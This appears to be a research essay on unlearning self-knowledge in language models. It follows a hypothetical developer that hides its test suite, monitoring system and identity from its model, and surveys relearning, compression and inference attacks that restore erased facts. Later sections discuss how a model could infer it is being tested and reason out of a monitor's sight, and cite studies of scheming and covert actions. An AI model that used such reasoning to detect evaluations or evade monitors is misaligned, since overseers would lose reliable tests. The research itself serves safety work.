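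Ordinary fine-tuning can also suppress knowledge without immediately erasing it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the other three but still understood them in prompts. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

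The same thing happened with an eight-layer model that had learned English and French. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing French, but its internal representation of French began to decay only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before the decay, but much less readily if they did so afterwards.

Silencing an output takes time proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, because training pushes the weights steadily in one direction. Losing the underlying representation takes time proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Luo and colleagues attribute this loss to random variation in the updates, which moves the weights away from their old values much more slowly than a steady push would. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to silence the output and quadruples the time to lose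 the representation. Long training might eventually destroy hidden self-knowledge, but presumably it would also wear away any other knowledge that the training data don't exercise.

### Layered unlearning

If one inhibitor is the weakness, several might be harder to remove. Qian and colleagues tested this by splitting the forget set into $k$ parts, $F_1$ to $F_k$, and unlearning them in stages:

$$\theta_i = U(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i,\; R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k)$$

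$U$ is any standard unlearning method, whose arguments are the starting weights, the forget set and the retain set, and $R$ is the usual retain set. With three parts, A, B and C, the model first unlearns A while training to retain B and C. An inhibitor that blocks everything would block B and C too, so the model needs one specific to A. Next it unlearns A and B while training to retain C, and finally it unlearns all three.

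Retraining on C should then remove only the inhibitor that covers all three parts, so A and B stay blocked. Retraining on A should remove every inhibitor, because all of them cover A.

The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions that Zephyr answered correctly, where guessing gives 25%. The attacker retrained the model either on multiple-choice questions or on plain text about the same facts.

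| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, plain text | Layered RMU, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |

The barrier works in one direction. After retraining on questions from C, accuracy on A stayed at about the level of guessing, but retraining on A brought back more of C in the layered model than in the ordinary one. Retraining on plain text weakened the protection considerably. With SimNPO instead of RMU, the barrier worked partly in both directions, though the gains were smaller.

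The method also takes more computation and needs careful tuning at every stage. The model has to distinguish every pair of parts, and the number of pairs grows as $k(k-1)/2$, so the method soon becomes impractical as parts are added. Qian and colleagues didn't test retraining on unrelated data, which in the forum experiment was enough to restore the biology knowledge RMU had erased.

Latent could use the one-way barrier by putting facts about its private test suite and monitoring system in A, and Pangolin's name and maker in C. Later post-training would restate the facts in C, while those in A might stay blocked. But post-training consists of dialogues and documents, which are closer to plain text than to multiple-choice questions.

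The inhibitor also didn't fully explain recovery in the toy classifier. When neighbouring clusters belonged to the same group, so that A and B lay in different areas, much less of A returned, whichever unlearning method the researchers had used. Recovery seems to depend on how much the erased material has in common.

### Overlap with ordinary text

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, studied what erased material has in common with other text. They collected a model's activations on text about hazardous biology and found the directions along which these activations vary most (the top principal components). In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 directions also account for 36% of the variation on harmless biology text. These directions correspond to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", or to "the" and "a". The low-variance directions respond to much narrower subjects, such as a particular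 virus strain.

Unlearning methods put between 33% and 41% of their weight changes into those top 50 directions, and a simulated attacker who fine-tuned on the erased text put in 34%. The attacker and the developer are therefore changing much the same part of the model, so the attacker can easily reverse what the developer did. Changes to this part of the model also explain why unlearning damages general ability.

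The weight changes that would unlearn two facts are especially similar when the facts have the same sentence form. For a small Llama, the change that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" was 84% similar to the change for another country's capital, but only 7% to 10% similar to the change for facts like "water contains hydrogen". *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. Questions about other people in the same format restored erased answers, while text about the same people in a different format did not. Form and topic probably both matter, since an earlier benchmark found that topic mattered most, and Hu and colleagues restored erased biology knowledge with ordinary articles. If form matters, later training on "Which company developed the iPhone?" might help restore Pangolin's answer to "Which company developed you?"

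Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give the overlap explanation a mathematical form. They estimate that after $T$ steps of relearning, the share of the unlearning that the attacker has reversed along direction $k$ is

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has reversed 90% of the change along the high-variance direction, only about 2% of the change along the other has gone. The formula relies on a linear approximation of the model, and it assumes that the attacker's data share the main directions of the erased data. In their measurements, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the top directions and much less along the others.

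### RepSelect

RepSelect confines the unlearning to directions that ordinary text uses little. It takes one pass through the forget set:

1. Train a small temporary add-on (a LoRA adapter, described below) on the forget set, so that the model shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour openly.
2. Add up the gradients for unlearning over the whole forget set without applying them.
3. Find the 512 strongest directions in the total and shrink the update along each of them.
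4. Apply the update once and discard the add-on.

For an activation $a$, the shrinking works as follows:

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

The $v_i$ are the directions, $\lambda_i$ is the variance along each, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 variances. The part of $a$ along $v_i$ is multiplied by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, so only 1% of it remains if the variance along $v_i$ is a hundred times the smallest. RepSelect treats the gradients at each layer's output the same way, and it needs no retain set.

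Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on four families of models, using it to unlearn 189 biology questions and a set of dialogues about animal abuse. They stopped every method once it had changed the model's behavior on ordinary text by a fixed small amount. Then they fine-tuned each model for ten passes on related erased material and recorded the highest probability it gave to the erased answers. RepSelect lowered that probability by 8 to 50 times as much as the best of five standard methods on biology, and by 4 to 15 times as much on animal abuse. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within one or two points of the original.

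Those multiples need some caution because, on Gemma 4, NPO and RMU barely changed the biology answers within the permitted disturbance, and a large multiple of a tiny drop can still be small. Xiao and colleagues give absolute figures for a closely related approach, using Deeb and Roger's test with Llama 3.1 8B. They started from a method that changes the output of the model's MLP layers, which seem to hold much of its factual knowledge. They then added CIR, an earlier gradient filter by Sondej and Yang, and their own filter, MCU, which removes the top directions from the unlearning loss. The table shows accuracy on the held-out erased facts after retraining, where guessing gives 25%.

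| Erased facts | Original model | MLP method alone | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 55.8 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 58.8 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Dates | 68.4 | 51.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

MMLU accuracy with both filters was between 63.8% and 64.7%, compared with 65.1% originally. These are the most encouraging results so far for knowledge from pretraining, since Deeb and Roger had recovered at least 88% of it from every method they tried. MCU alone did much less, lowering accuracy after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9% when added to RMU on cybersecurity.

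Both papers leave other kinds of attack to future work, and Sondej and colleagues say they still need to test larger forget sets. Since recovery depends so heavily on the learning rate, a method could also look resistant until somebody tries a rate that recovers the knowledge.

### Surviving facts or an easily filled gap

The Harry Potter thought experiment suggests another explanation for fast relearning. Unlearning might remove every fact but leave a gap that a little training fills. In that case, quick recovery doesn't show that the facts survived, and Deeb and Roger's test is too strict. Roger replied that developers should still worry about such a gap, because people misusing the model might fill it too.

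For safety, I think Roger is right, because the developer cares whether the knowledge can return. But the fix depends on which explanation is true. If the facts survived, a better unlearning method might remove them. If only the gap is left, the developer would have to change the knowledge around it or fill it with something else.

Deeb and Roger's test largely answers the question for arbitrary facts. A model might infer from a gap in its knowledge that it lacks a date for Pac-Man, but it couldn't infer from the gap that the date is 1980. The gap explanation is more plausible for the characters of a novel, or for a skill, where the surrounding knowledge limits what could be missing.

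Fast relearning alone is weaker evidence that a model kept the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English only. They trained the first model to copy the reference model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the model that had once known Korean learned it much faster. The same happened with multiplication and division. So two models can give matching answers without having equivalent weights. But Korean isn't a list of independent facts, and the experiment can't show whether the model kept Korean itself or only something that made Korean easier to learn.

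*Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, suggests that the advantage can come from quite general sound processing. Models that heard German and then only French relearned German faster than models that had never heard it learned it. Swapping layers between the two kinds of model showed that most of the advantage came from the earliest layers, which process sound before the model represents it as speech sounds.

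To separate the two explanations, a tester would need a set of arbitrary facts and a reference model that never saw them. The tester would retrain the unlearned model and the reference model on half of the facts, then test both on the other half. If the unlearned model scored higher on that half, the answers must have survived. If it learned the training half faster but scored no higher on the other half, only a gap or some general preparation had survived. Deeb and Roger's test with birthdays came close to the second result. After unlearning with gradient difference and retraining, their model scored little better on the held-out birthdays than a model that had never learned them.

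### Training against simulated attacks

Several kinds of methods try to make relearning harder. TAR (tamper-resistant safeguards) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks have little effect. RepNoise instead turns the model's activations on harmful text into noise.

RepNoise and TAR have both failed against small changes in the attack. According to Roger, RepNoise fails if the attacker picks the right learning rate, and TAR fails against LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. He thought TAR's developers could include LoRA among the simulated attacks, but found it worrying that the protection hadn't carried over without this. In 2024 he knew of no such method for language models that resisted more than particular forms of fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues reached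 a similar conclusion about defences against relearning in general.

Roger warned that if a developer could make a model truly resistant to fine-tuning, the model's knowledge might remain hidden behind a password and the model could still pass a retraining test. The test works only because fine-tuning normally recovers hidden knowledge. A low recovery rate is therefore weaker evidence of removal when the unlearning method blocks fine-tuning.

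### Flatter minima

Fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights, so another approach looks for weights at which small changes do little. In the notation used earlier, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho}\; \ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f)\Big] + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The inner maximization finds the small change $\delta$, no larger than $\rho$, that most undoes the forgetting. Training then lowers the forget loss at that worst point. This technique, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), leads to weights in a flat region of the loss rather than at a sharp minimum.

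The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that NPO with SAM matches TAR's robustness with far less computation. Matching TAR is a modest achievement, given how TAR fails. Xiao and colleagues found that SAM's benefit varied between settings and often came with a loss of general ability. This isn't surprising, since the objective covers only changes up to size $\rho$, and an attacker can exceed that size by training for longer or at a higher learning rate.

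### Distillation into a new or damaged copy

If the old weights preserve the knowledge, a developer can use distillation to train a new model without them. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues unlearned a skill from a model and then trained a randomly initialised student on that model's outputs. The student copied what the teacher still did, but learned the erased skill much more slowly than the teacher relearned it. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

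Training a student from scratch costs a great deal, so they also tried a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model, and at $\alpha = 1$ none of the old weights remain. A more heavily damaged model needs more repair but is also more resistant to recovery. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

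No published attack seems to have broken that strongest setting, and Lee and colleagues judged their method by whichever of several learning rates worked best for the attacker. But their language model had only 100 million parameters and was trained on two billion tokens. For a frontier model, 60% of the cost of pretraining would still be enormous.

The method also depends on how thoroughly the teacher has unlearned, because the student could relearn anything the teacher still reveals. RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the erased arithmetic, compared with 1.3% for a method that trains the model towards maximum uncertainty, and the student trained from the RMU teacher was noticeably less resistant to recovery. This weakness would be worse for self-knowledge, because a forget set could hardly cover every document that mentions a company's models.

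### Constrained optimisation

Most unlearning losses use a fixed weight to balance forgetting against retaining. Constrained methods set a limit on the damage instead. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, alternate several steps of ordinary training on the retain set with one step of forgetting. If the retain loss goes over its limit, the penalty for further damage rises sharply, and it comes down only slowly afterwards. The forget loss for each token is

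$$\max(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p))$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, $V$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and $\tau$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the model is uncertain enough, the loss is zero and training leaves that token alone. This avoids the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent.

BLADE's combined score for forgetting and retaining on the MUSE Books benchmark was 0.818, against 0.753 for the best competitor. It also stayed stable with forget sets four times as large and through four rounds of unlearning, both of which made its strongest competitor collapse. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call this robustness, but it is different from resistance to relearning. BLADE puts all its changes into LoRA adapters, and they consider it an advantage that switching the adapters off restores the original model. The original weights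 therefore still contain everything the model knew, and anyone who received the adapters as separate files could undo the unlearning without any training. Merging the adapters into the weights would prevent this but wouldn't remove the knowledge.

### Which explanation fits self-knowledge

The overlap explanation seems to fit most self-knowledge better. What Pangolin knows about its own training overlaps with what it knows about machine learning in general, and what it knows about Latent appears in news stories that resemble those about any other company. Later training on either subject would use the same directions. An inhibitor is more likely where Latent has trained Pangolin to deny something or to refuse a question. A single habit of refusing could then cover every question about its origins, and training on a few dialogues in which Pangolin introduces itself might break it.

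If this is right, RepSelect and MCU would work best on the narrowest facts. The name of a monitoring system, which perhaps appears in a handful of documents, probably lies along low-variance directions, where these methods make most of their changes. The fact that Pangolin is a language model affects nearly everything it writes as an assistant, so it probably lies along high-variance directions, which these methods are designed to leave mostly unchanged.

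Sondej and colleagues found that the weight change for the fact about Paris was only about 50% similar to the change for the same sentence in German or Spanish, and much less similar for Russian and Portuguese. So Latent would probably also have to write its forget set in every language people use to discuss its models.

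## Recovery through prompts, compression and inference

Unlearned knowledge can also come back without relearning. A user may recover it by rewording a question or asking it several times, and a developer may undo the unlearning by compressing the model. The model may also read the missing fact in its input, or work it out from facts it has kept. Researchers have measured these effects on news articles, novels, hazardous biology and encyclopaedia facts, but apparently not on self-knowledge. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen evaluation awareness, even if nobody teaches the model anything about tests.

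### Rewording and repeating a question

An unlearned model may fail to answer because it no longer responds to the words that used to lead it to the answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested this idea. They left out one token of a question at a time and measured how much less likely the answer became:

$$C(x_i, y) = \text{LP}(x, y) - \text{LP}(x \setminus x_i,\; y)$$

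Here $x$ is the question, $x_i$ is the missing token, $y$ is the answer, and LP is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The tokens with the largest positive $C$ are the question's keywords.

One study applied six unlearning methods to three models, using BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and hazardous biology. When a model still knew the answer to a news question, it relied on roughly the same keywords as before in 70% of cases. When it had forgotten the answer, the figure was 35%. The difference was much smaller for biology, at 24% against 18%.

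Zhang and colleagues added a short instruction to each question, such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern", without changing the model. On average, this brought back 51% of the lost answers about the news, 31% of those about Harry Potter and 54% of those about biology. Repeating the question without an instruction brought back 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively.

The keywords came from the model before unlearning, and Zhang and colleagues tried several combinations for each question. The results therefore show what a developer with the original model could recover, and an ordinary user would probably recover less. Trying several combinations also gives a model more chances to answer correctly by luck, especially in biology, where the questions have only four options.

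Repeating a question works because a model usually chooses each token partly at random, so its answers can differ. A 2026 experiment tested this on a small Llama 2 after using LUNAR to make it forget invented legal contracts. LUNAR retrains a single weight matrix so that the model answers "I don't know" to questions about the erased material. The model answered about 5% of the questions correctly when asked once, but gave at least one correct answer to about 30% of them in 16 attempts.

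If every question had the same 5% chance of a correct answer, 16 attempts would succeed for

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

of the questions. The lower figure suggests that the correct answers were concentrated in a minority of questions, and that LUNAR hid the rest better. An average over all questions can thus make a few badly hidden facts look safe.

The experimenter also trained the LUNAR model with GRPO, rewarding answers that resembled the correct ones. After five passes, it answered 60% of the questions correctly on the first attempt. Most of the weight changes were in layers before the edited matrix, so training had bypassed the edit. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can revive unlearned facts, but the reward depended on the erased answers. It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks would do the same.

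For self-knowledge, an occasional correct answer is harder to interpret. If Pangolin named Latent in one of 20 answers and other companies in the rest, a user wouldn't know which name to believe. A model never trained on Latent's connection to Pangolin might also name Latent occasionally, because the company is well known, so a tester would have to compare how often Pangolin and a reference model name it. A long chain of thought gives a model many chances to produce an erased fact, but the model would still have to recognise that the fact is correct.

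### Rounding and pruning the weights

Compression makes a model take up less memory. The most common kind, quantization, rounds the weights so that the computer can store each one in fewer bits. In the simplest scheme, the distance between neighbouring rounded values is

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest weights and $N$ is the number of bits. With 4 bits, there are only 16 possible values.

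Unlearning changes the weights very little, because developers use low learning rates and a retain loss to protect the model's other abilities. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured the changes in a Llama 2 model that had unlearned news articles by gradient difference. The average weight moved by 0.00003, and 83% of the weights didn't move. Rounding to 4 bits used steps of 0.268, so a weight at a random position between two rounding boundaries had only about one chance in 9,000 of crossing one after an average change. Even the largest change, 0.0165, was less than a tenth of a step. After rounding, more than 99.9% of the weights matched those of the rounded original, which still knew the articles.

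This calculation somewhat exaggerates the problem, because compression software usually sets a separate step for each block of weights, which makes many steps smaller. But tests of compressed models show the same effect. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The table gives scores out of 100 for how closely a model could continue passages from the books (erased text) and how well it answered questions about material it should have kept (retained knowledge). Both unlearning methods penalized the model for drifting from the original model on retain text.

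| Model | Erased text, full precision | Erased text, 4-bit | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Reference model | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

After rounding, the unlearned models behaved much like the rounded original. The reference model barely changed on the erased text, so rounding doesn't create knowledge that a model never had. Rounding also undid the damage that unlearning had done to the models' retained knowledge, so a developer who checked only for usefulness would think that compression had helped.

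On news articles, Wang and colleagues' unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits has much less effect.

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, usually the smallest. A small 2026 experiment tested pruning on a Llama 3.1 model that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors by gradient difference. Before pruning, the model gave the erased answers an average probability of 0.03. Pruning the smallest 20% of the weights raised this to 0.98, almost the original model's 0.99. At 30% pruning, the probability exceeded 0.93 for models unlearned with gradient difference, SimNPO and RMU.

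Gradient difference made many of its largest changes to weights that were close to zero. Setting such a weight to exactly zero removes the change and has little other effect on the model. The pruning method of Chen and colleagues instead chooses weights by how much they matter for the forget set.

In the same experiment, SimNPO changed the weights two to four times as much as gradient difference and RMU did. After 4-bit rounding, the erased answers had a probability of 0.21 with SimNPO, 0.67 with gradient difference and 0.65 with RMU. This supports the view that rounding can restore erased knowledge because unlearning changes the weights too little, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

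Recovery also depends on the details of compression. *DurableUn* (2026) found recovery in models that combined 4-bit weights with LoRA adapters, but not after the adapters were merged into the weights. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites up to 83% recovery in the study that first documented the problem, but its own gradient-based methods gained only 0.06 to 0.07. Forgetting with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) largely survived 4-bit rounding, with the model's knowledge of the erased news rising by about 9 points out of 100 and its knowledge of the erased books falling by about 5.

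One remedy is to make fewer but larger changes. If unlearning concentrates the same total change (measured as a distance in weight space) in a share $s$ of the weights, each change becomes $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as large, or ten times as large when $s$ is 1%. *Forgetting That Sticks* applies this by changing only the weights that seem to store the fact and setting a minimum size for each change.

Wang and colleagues instead simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and change only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news articles, this lowered an NPO model's score on erased knowledge after 4-bit rounding from 53.7 to 29.3, below the reference model's 36.0. But its score on retained knowledge also fell considerably, from 48.8 to 31.6.

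Mishra and Mehreen added a loss intended to push the unlearned model's outputs further from the original's, expecting that this would require larger weight changes. Their results don't support this. After 4-bit rounding, ordinary gradient difference reproduced the erased articles with a score of 24.4 out of 100, and the versions with the added loss scored between 24.2 and 37.0. A likely reason is that many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, and rounding still removes them.

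Latent could deal with compression by testing the exact version of Pangolin it deploys. But if it publishes the weights, anyone can compress them, as people often do to run models on their own computers.

### Facts supplied in the input

Contextual utility is a model's ability to use an unlearned fact when the fact appears in its input. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* introduced the term for cases where a company must remove information from a model's weights but users may still legitimately supply it. For example, a person might ask for their records to be erased and later paste them into a conversation to get help with a form.

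Existing unlearning methods often destroy a model's ability to use forgotten information when the prompt supplies it. In tests on TOFU's invented authors, the prompt stated the answer and the model had only to use it. Six unlearning methods lowered the score on this task by between 15.5% and 100% in a small Gemma model, and all but one did similar damage to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen. The exception, UNDIAL, trains a model towards new answers instead of penalising the old ones. It preserved this ability best, but erased less than RMU and NPO.

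The proposed repair adds a third term to the usual unlearning objective. In the notation used earlier, this gives

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r) + \lambda_c\,\ell_c(\theta; D_c)$$

$D_c$ contains the forget questions with the relevant facts added to the prompt. The loss $\ell_c$ measures how far the model's replies to these prompts drift from the original model's, and $\lambda_c$ sets its weight. The average score for using supplied facts, out of 1, rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. Recall without the supplied facts changed by only two or three percentage points. A model can therefore learn to withhold a fact when the prompt doesn't mention it and use it normally when the prompt does.

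Pangolin would need this ability to follow the system prompt of a bank that uses it. But system prompts often state the assistant's name and maker, along with the date, and such a prompt would give back the name and maker that Latent had unlearned.

A system prompt can also restore more knowledge than it states. Suppose Pangolin has forgotten who made it but still remembers an article describing how Latent disguises its safety tests. Once the system prompt says that Latent made Pangolin, the model can infer that the article applies to it. Unlearning only who made the model would therefore achieve little. Removing the article's contents would help more, because an ordinary system prompt doesn't repeat them.

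If the current date is many months later than the latest events the model remembers, pretraining is probably long over, and the model may be serving real users. Testers can weaken this clue by putting a later date in their own prompts.

Documents and web search supply the details that a system prompt leaves out. A model asked to repair a company's testing software has to read it, and a model with a search tool can look up the system cards that developers publish. O'Brien and colleagues found that even models trained on filtered data can use the missing information when it appears in their context, so removing a fact more thoroughly from the weights would not prevent this kind of recovery.

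Latent could leave out the contextual term for its most sensitive facts, such as the name of its monitoring system, and hope that Pangolin fails to use them even when it reads them. Nobody seems to have tested such a selective failure. It would also hinder any work that involves the monitoring system, and if Pangolin became incoherent whenever a document mentioned that system, this would reveal that the model had been edited.

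### Deducing a fact from what remains

A model may still know other facts that imply the erased one. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

They tested how much this matters on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 200 encyclopaedia facts for each model and five unlearning methods. After unlearning a fact, they asked the model about related facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers, and collected those it affirmed with enough confidence. They then gave the collection to a stronger model, the judge, which rated from 0 to 5 how well the erased fact could be inferred from it. The effectiveness of unlearning is the average of

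$$\frac{f_{\text{before}} - f_{\text{after}}}{f_{\text{before}}}$$

where $f$ is the judge's rating. If the rating falls from 5 to 3, the effectiveness is 0.4.

This effectiveness was usually at least 20% lower than when they considered only the model's knowledge of the erased fact itself. One Llama model had apparently forgotten that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and knew that this company owned Brookfield Place. From these two facts, the judge inferred the forgotten one.

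These results need care because the judge did the reasoning. The experiment shows that the clues survived, but not that the unlearned model could have combined them. Many of the percentages also compare small numbers. With gradient ascent on the full Llama and plain sentences as the unlearning text, effectiveness fell from 0.157 on the fact alone to 0.076 with the related facts included, but the method had hardly worked to begin with. It worked much better with questions and answers, scoring 0.796 and 0.622, but then only 26% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

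In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearned models could still answer questions that depend on an erased fact. For example, to name the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive, a model has to know that Elon Musk runs Tesla and that he was born in Pretoria, so it should fail if it has really forgotten that Musk runs Tesla.

They unlearned 5% of a set of these single facts from Llama 3.1 8B, using NPO combined with training on retained facts. The share of single facts they could extract fell from 99.2% to 66.8%, while the share for combined questions fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. In the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, the share for single facts fell much further, from 89.1% to 36.6%, but the share for combined questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. The rise may reflect the added training on retained facts, since it also occurred for combined questions with no erased fact.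 Phi's free-form answers became less accurate on both erased and retained questions, which looks more like general damage than successful forgetting.

The combined answers may have survived because the model had learned a direct association between Tesla and Pretoria and did not need to deduce it, though the result is the same for the developer. Choi and colleagues proposed splitting each question into simpler ones and refusing to answer if the unlearned model is very uncertain about any of them. This method controls what the user sees but leaves the knowledge in the model, and it relies on the original model to answer the simpler questions.

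A similar deduction could give Pangolin back its developer's name. Suppose that Latent has unlearned the fact that it made Pangolin, in every wording, and that the system prompt doesn't mention Latent. The model still knows three things:

1. Its own name is Pangolin.
2. The customer-service assistant at Northgate, a bank, runs on Pangolin.
3. Northgate buys all its AI models directly from the company that develops them, and its only supplier is Latent.

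The second and third facts imply that Latent developed Pangolin, and the first makes this a fact about the model itself. If the model is 90% sure of each fact and the three are independent, it can be at least 73% sure of the conclusion ($0.9^3$), which is far better than guessing among all the AI companies it has heard of. A second, independent chain of the same strength, perhaps through another customer, would raise this to about 93% if either chain is enough to establish the developer's name.

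Latent could break the first chain by unlearning Northgate's contract, but it would have to find every other customer, news story and job advertisement that connects the two names. Each removal would also delete a harmless fact that a user might ask about. A private fact, such as the name of Latent's monitoring system, is easier to protect because no press coverage reveals it.

A monitor could catch this deduction only if the model wrote it out, and larger models may need fewer written steps.

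### Evaluation awareness from reinforcement learning

Inference depends on facts the model has kept, but later training can give a model evaluation awareness that unlearning did not affect. In a study that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, the rise from 2% to 20.6% mentioned earlier occurred during an experimental training run that aimed only to improve capabilities. According to the related-work survey in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the run included no training against scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend), so safety training can't explain the rise.

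Reinforcement learning probably has this effect because its tasks resemble tests. A model attempts thousands of artificial problems, and an automatic grader rewards some of its attempts. A model that considers how it will be graded may earn more reward, so training could strengthen this habit even if no training document describes grading. The habit would then carry over to safety tests, which are also artificial and usually graded. This explanation fits the findings but is speculative.

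How much the awareness changes behaviour is disputed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* summarises several results:

- The Apollo and OpenAI study found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, so part of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may come from models noticing the tests.
- Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that mentions of being tested went along with safer behaviour across models, and that they caused the model Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often on one safety benchmark.
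- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only limited effects in open models. They compared the models' own answers with and without such mentions, and also inserted text into the models' reasoning.

These studies used different models and tests, which may explain the disagreement. Counting how often models mention being tested also misses some of the effect. In another 2026 experiment in the same survey, models trained on invented documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without ever saying they were being tested.

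This makes the forget set hard for Latent to write. Latent can list the documents that describe its test suite, but not what Pangolin learned from thousands of graded tasks, because that knowledge isn't written down anywhere. Latent could instead use transcripts in which Pangolin says it is being tested, but unlearning them might only teach Pangolin to stop saying so, like the Qwen model mentioned earlier.

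## Keeping self-knowledge out of training data

Fine-tuning can bring back unlearned knowledge because unlearning usually leaves it in the weights. Data filtering avoids this by leaving the chosen documents out of the training data, so the model never learns from them. Millidge proposed this for self-knowledge. A perfect filter would produce the reference model that unlearning methods try to imitate. But the developer has to choose the documents before pretraining starts, and can undo a mistake only by training again. Researchers have filtered out text about biology, weapons and AI systems, but nobody seems to have measured how much less self-knowledge a filtered model has.

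### How a filter selects documents

Pretraining data contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, and reading them all with a large model would take too much computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered in two stages. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few terms to need further checking and went straight into the training data. A classifier, a small model trained to sort texts into categories, scored the rest, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, and running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model.

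Keyword filtering would work badly for Latent because "latent" and "pangolin" are ordinary words. Removing every document that contains either word would discard articles about latent infections and the wildlife trade. Removing only documents that contain both would keep those articles but miss a blog post that described the company's test suite without naming the assistant. A classifier might catch that post if Latent had labelled enough similar ones.

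Anthropic's researchers compared six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored five of them with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged documents that the filter was right to flag, and $R$ is the share of harmful documents that it flagged. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team used the small model.

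These scores came from documents that language models wrote for the purpose, because no labelled data existed. On real training data, adding Sonnet's judgement as a second step made the filter ineffective, and the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

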